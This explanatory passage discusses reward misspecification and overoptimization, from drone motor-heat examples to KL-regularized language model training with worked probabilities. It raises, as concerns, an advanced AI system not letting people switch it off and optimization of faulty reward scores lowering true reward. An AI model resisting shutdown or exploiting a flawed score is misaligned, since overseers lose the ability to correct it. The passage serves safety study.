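Designers can't write a separate penalty for a harm that nobody has identified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the objective as optimization proceeds, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its importance, and that people use simplified objectives because they can't do that.

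Neth also considers the more modest strategy of stopping optimization when things start to get worse and then looking for a better objective. This requires only that people notice the decline and can stop. Drone engineers can do both, because an overheated motor is easy to notice and they can land the drone. With an advanced AI system, the harm may be harder to notice, and Neth points out that the strategy assumes the system will let people switch it off.

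Yudkowsky lists three main ways to avoid the problem: give the agent an objective that covers everything we care about, limit how hard every part of it optimizes, or make it prefer plans with little impact on the world. Adding motor heat to a drone's reward is a small step towards the first. Smoothness penalties are closest to the third, but they limit changes in the action rather than in the world.

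A cap on thrust limits the machine but leaves the optimizer as strong as before. The fastest plan for a car capped at 90% thrust is to use exactly 90% throughout. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to find, though this is much easier for a designer who can retrain a drone after each failure.

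### An analogy with language models

Language model training offers an analogy. If a model gives answer y with probability π(y), and that answer has reward r(y), the expected reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so maximizing it puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Developers often subtract from the expected reward β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model π_ref. The optimum is then π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cross and colleagues use the same form for what they call a Boltzmann optimizer, with optimizing power in place of 1/β. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, with rewards of 1 and 2. The second answer's probability rises to 23% if β is 1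 and to 99.96% if β is 0.1, so a weak penalty again allows a nearly extreme solution. Staying close to the reference model doesn't always help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible answers and two faulty scores. One score overrates poor answers that were rare at first, and optimizing it more strongly raises the true reward to about 0.666 and then lowers it to 0.398. The other overrates an answer that was already common, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the start.
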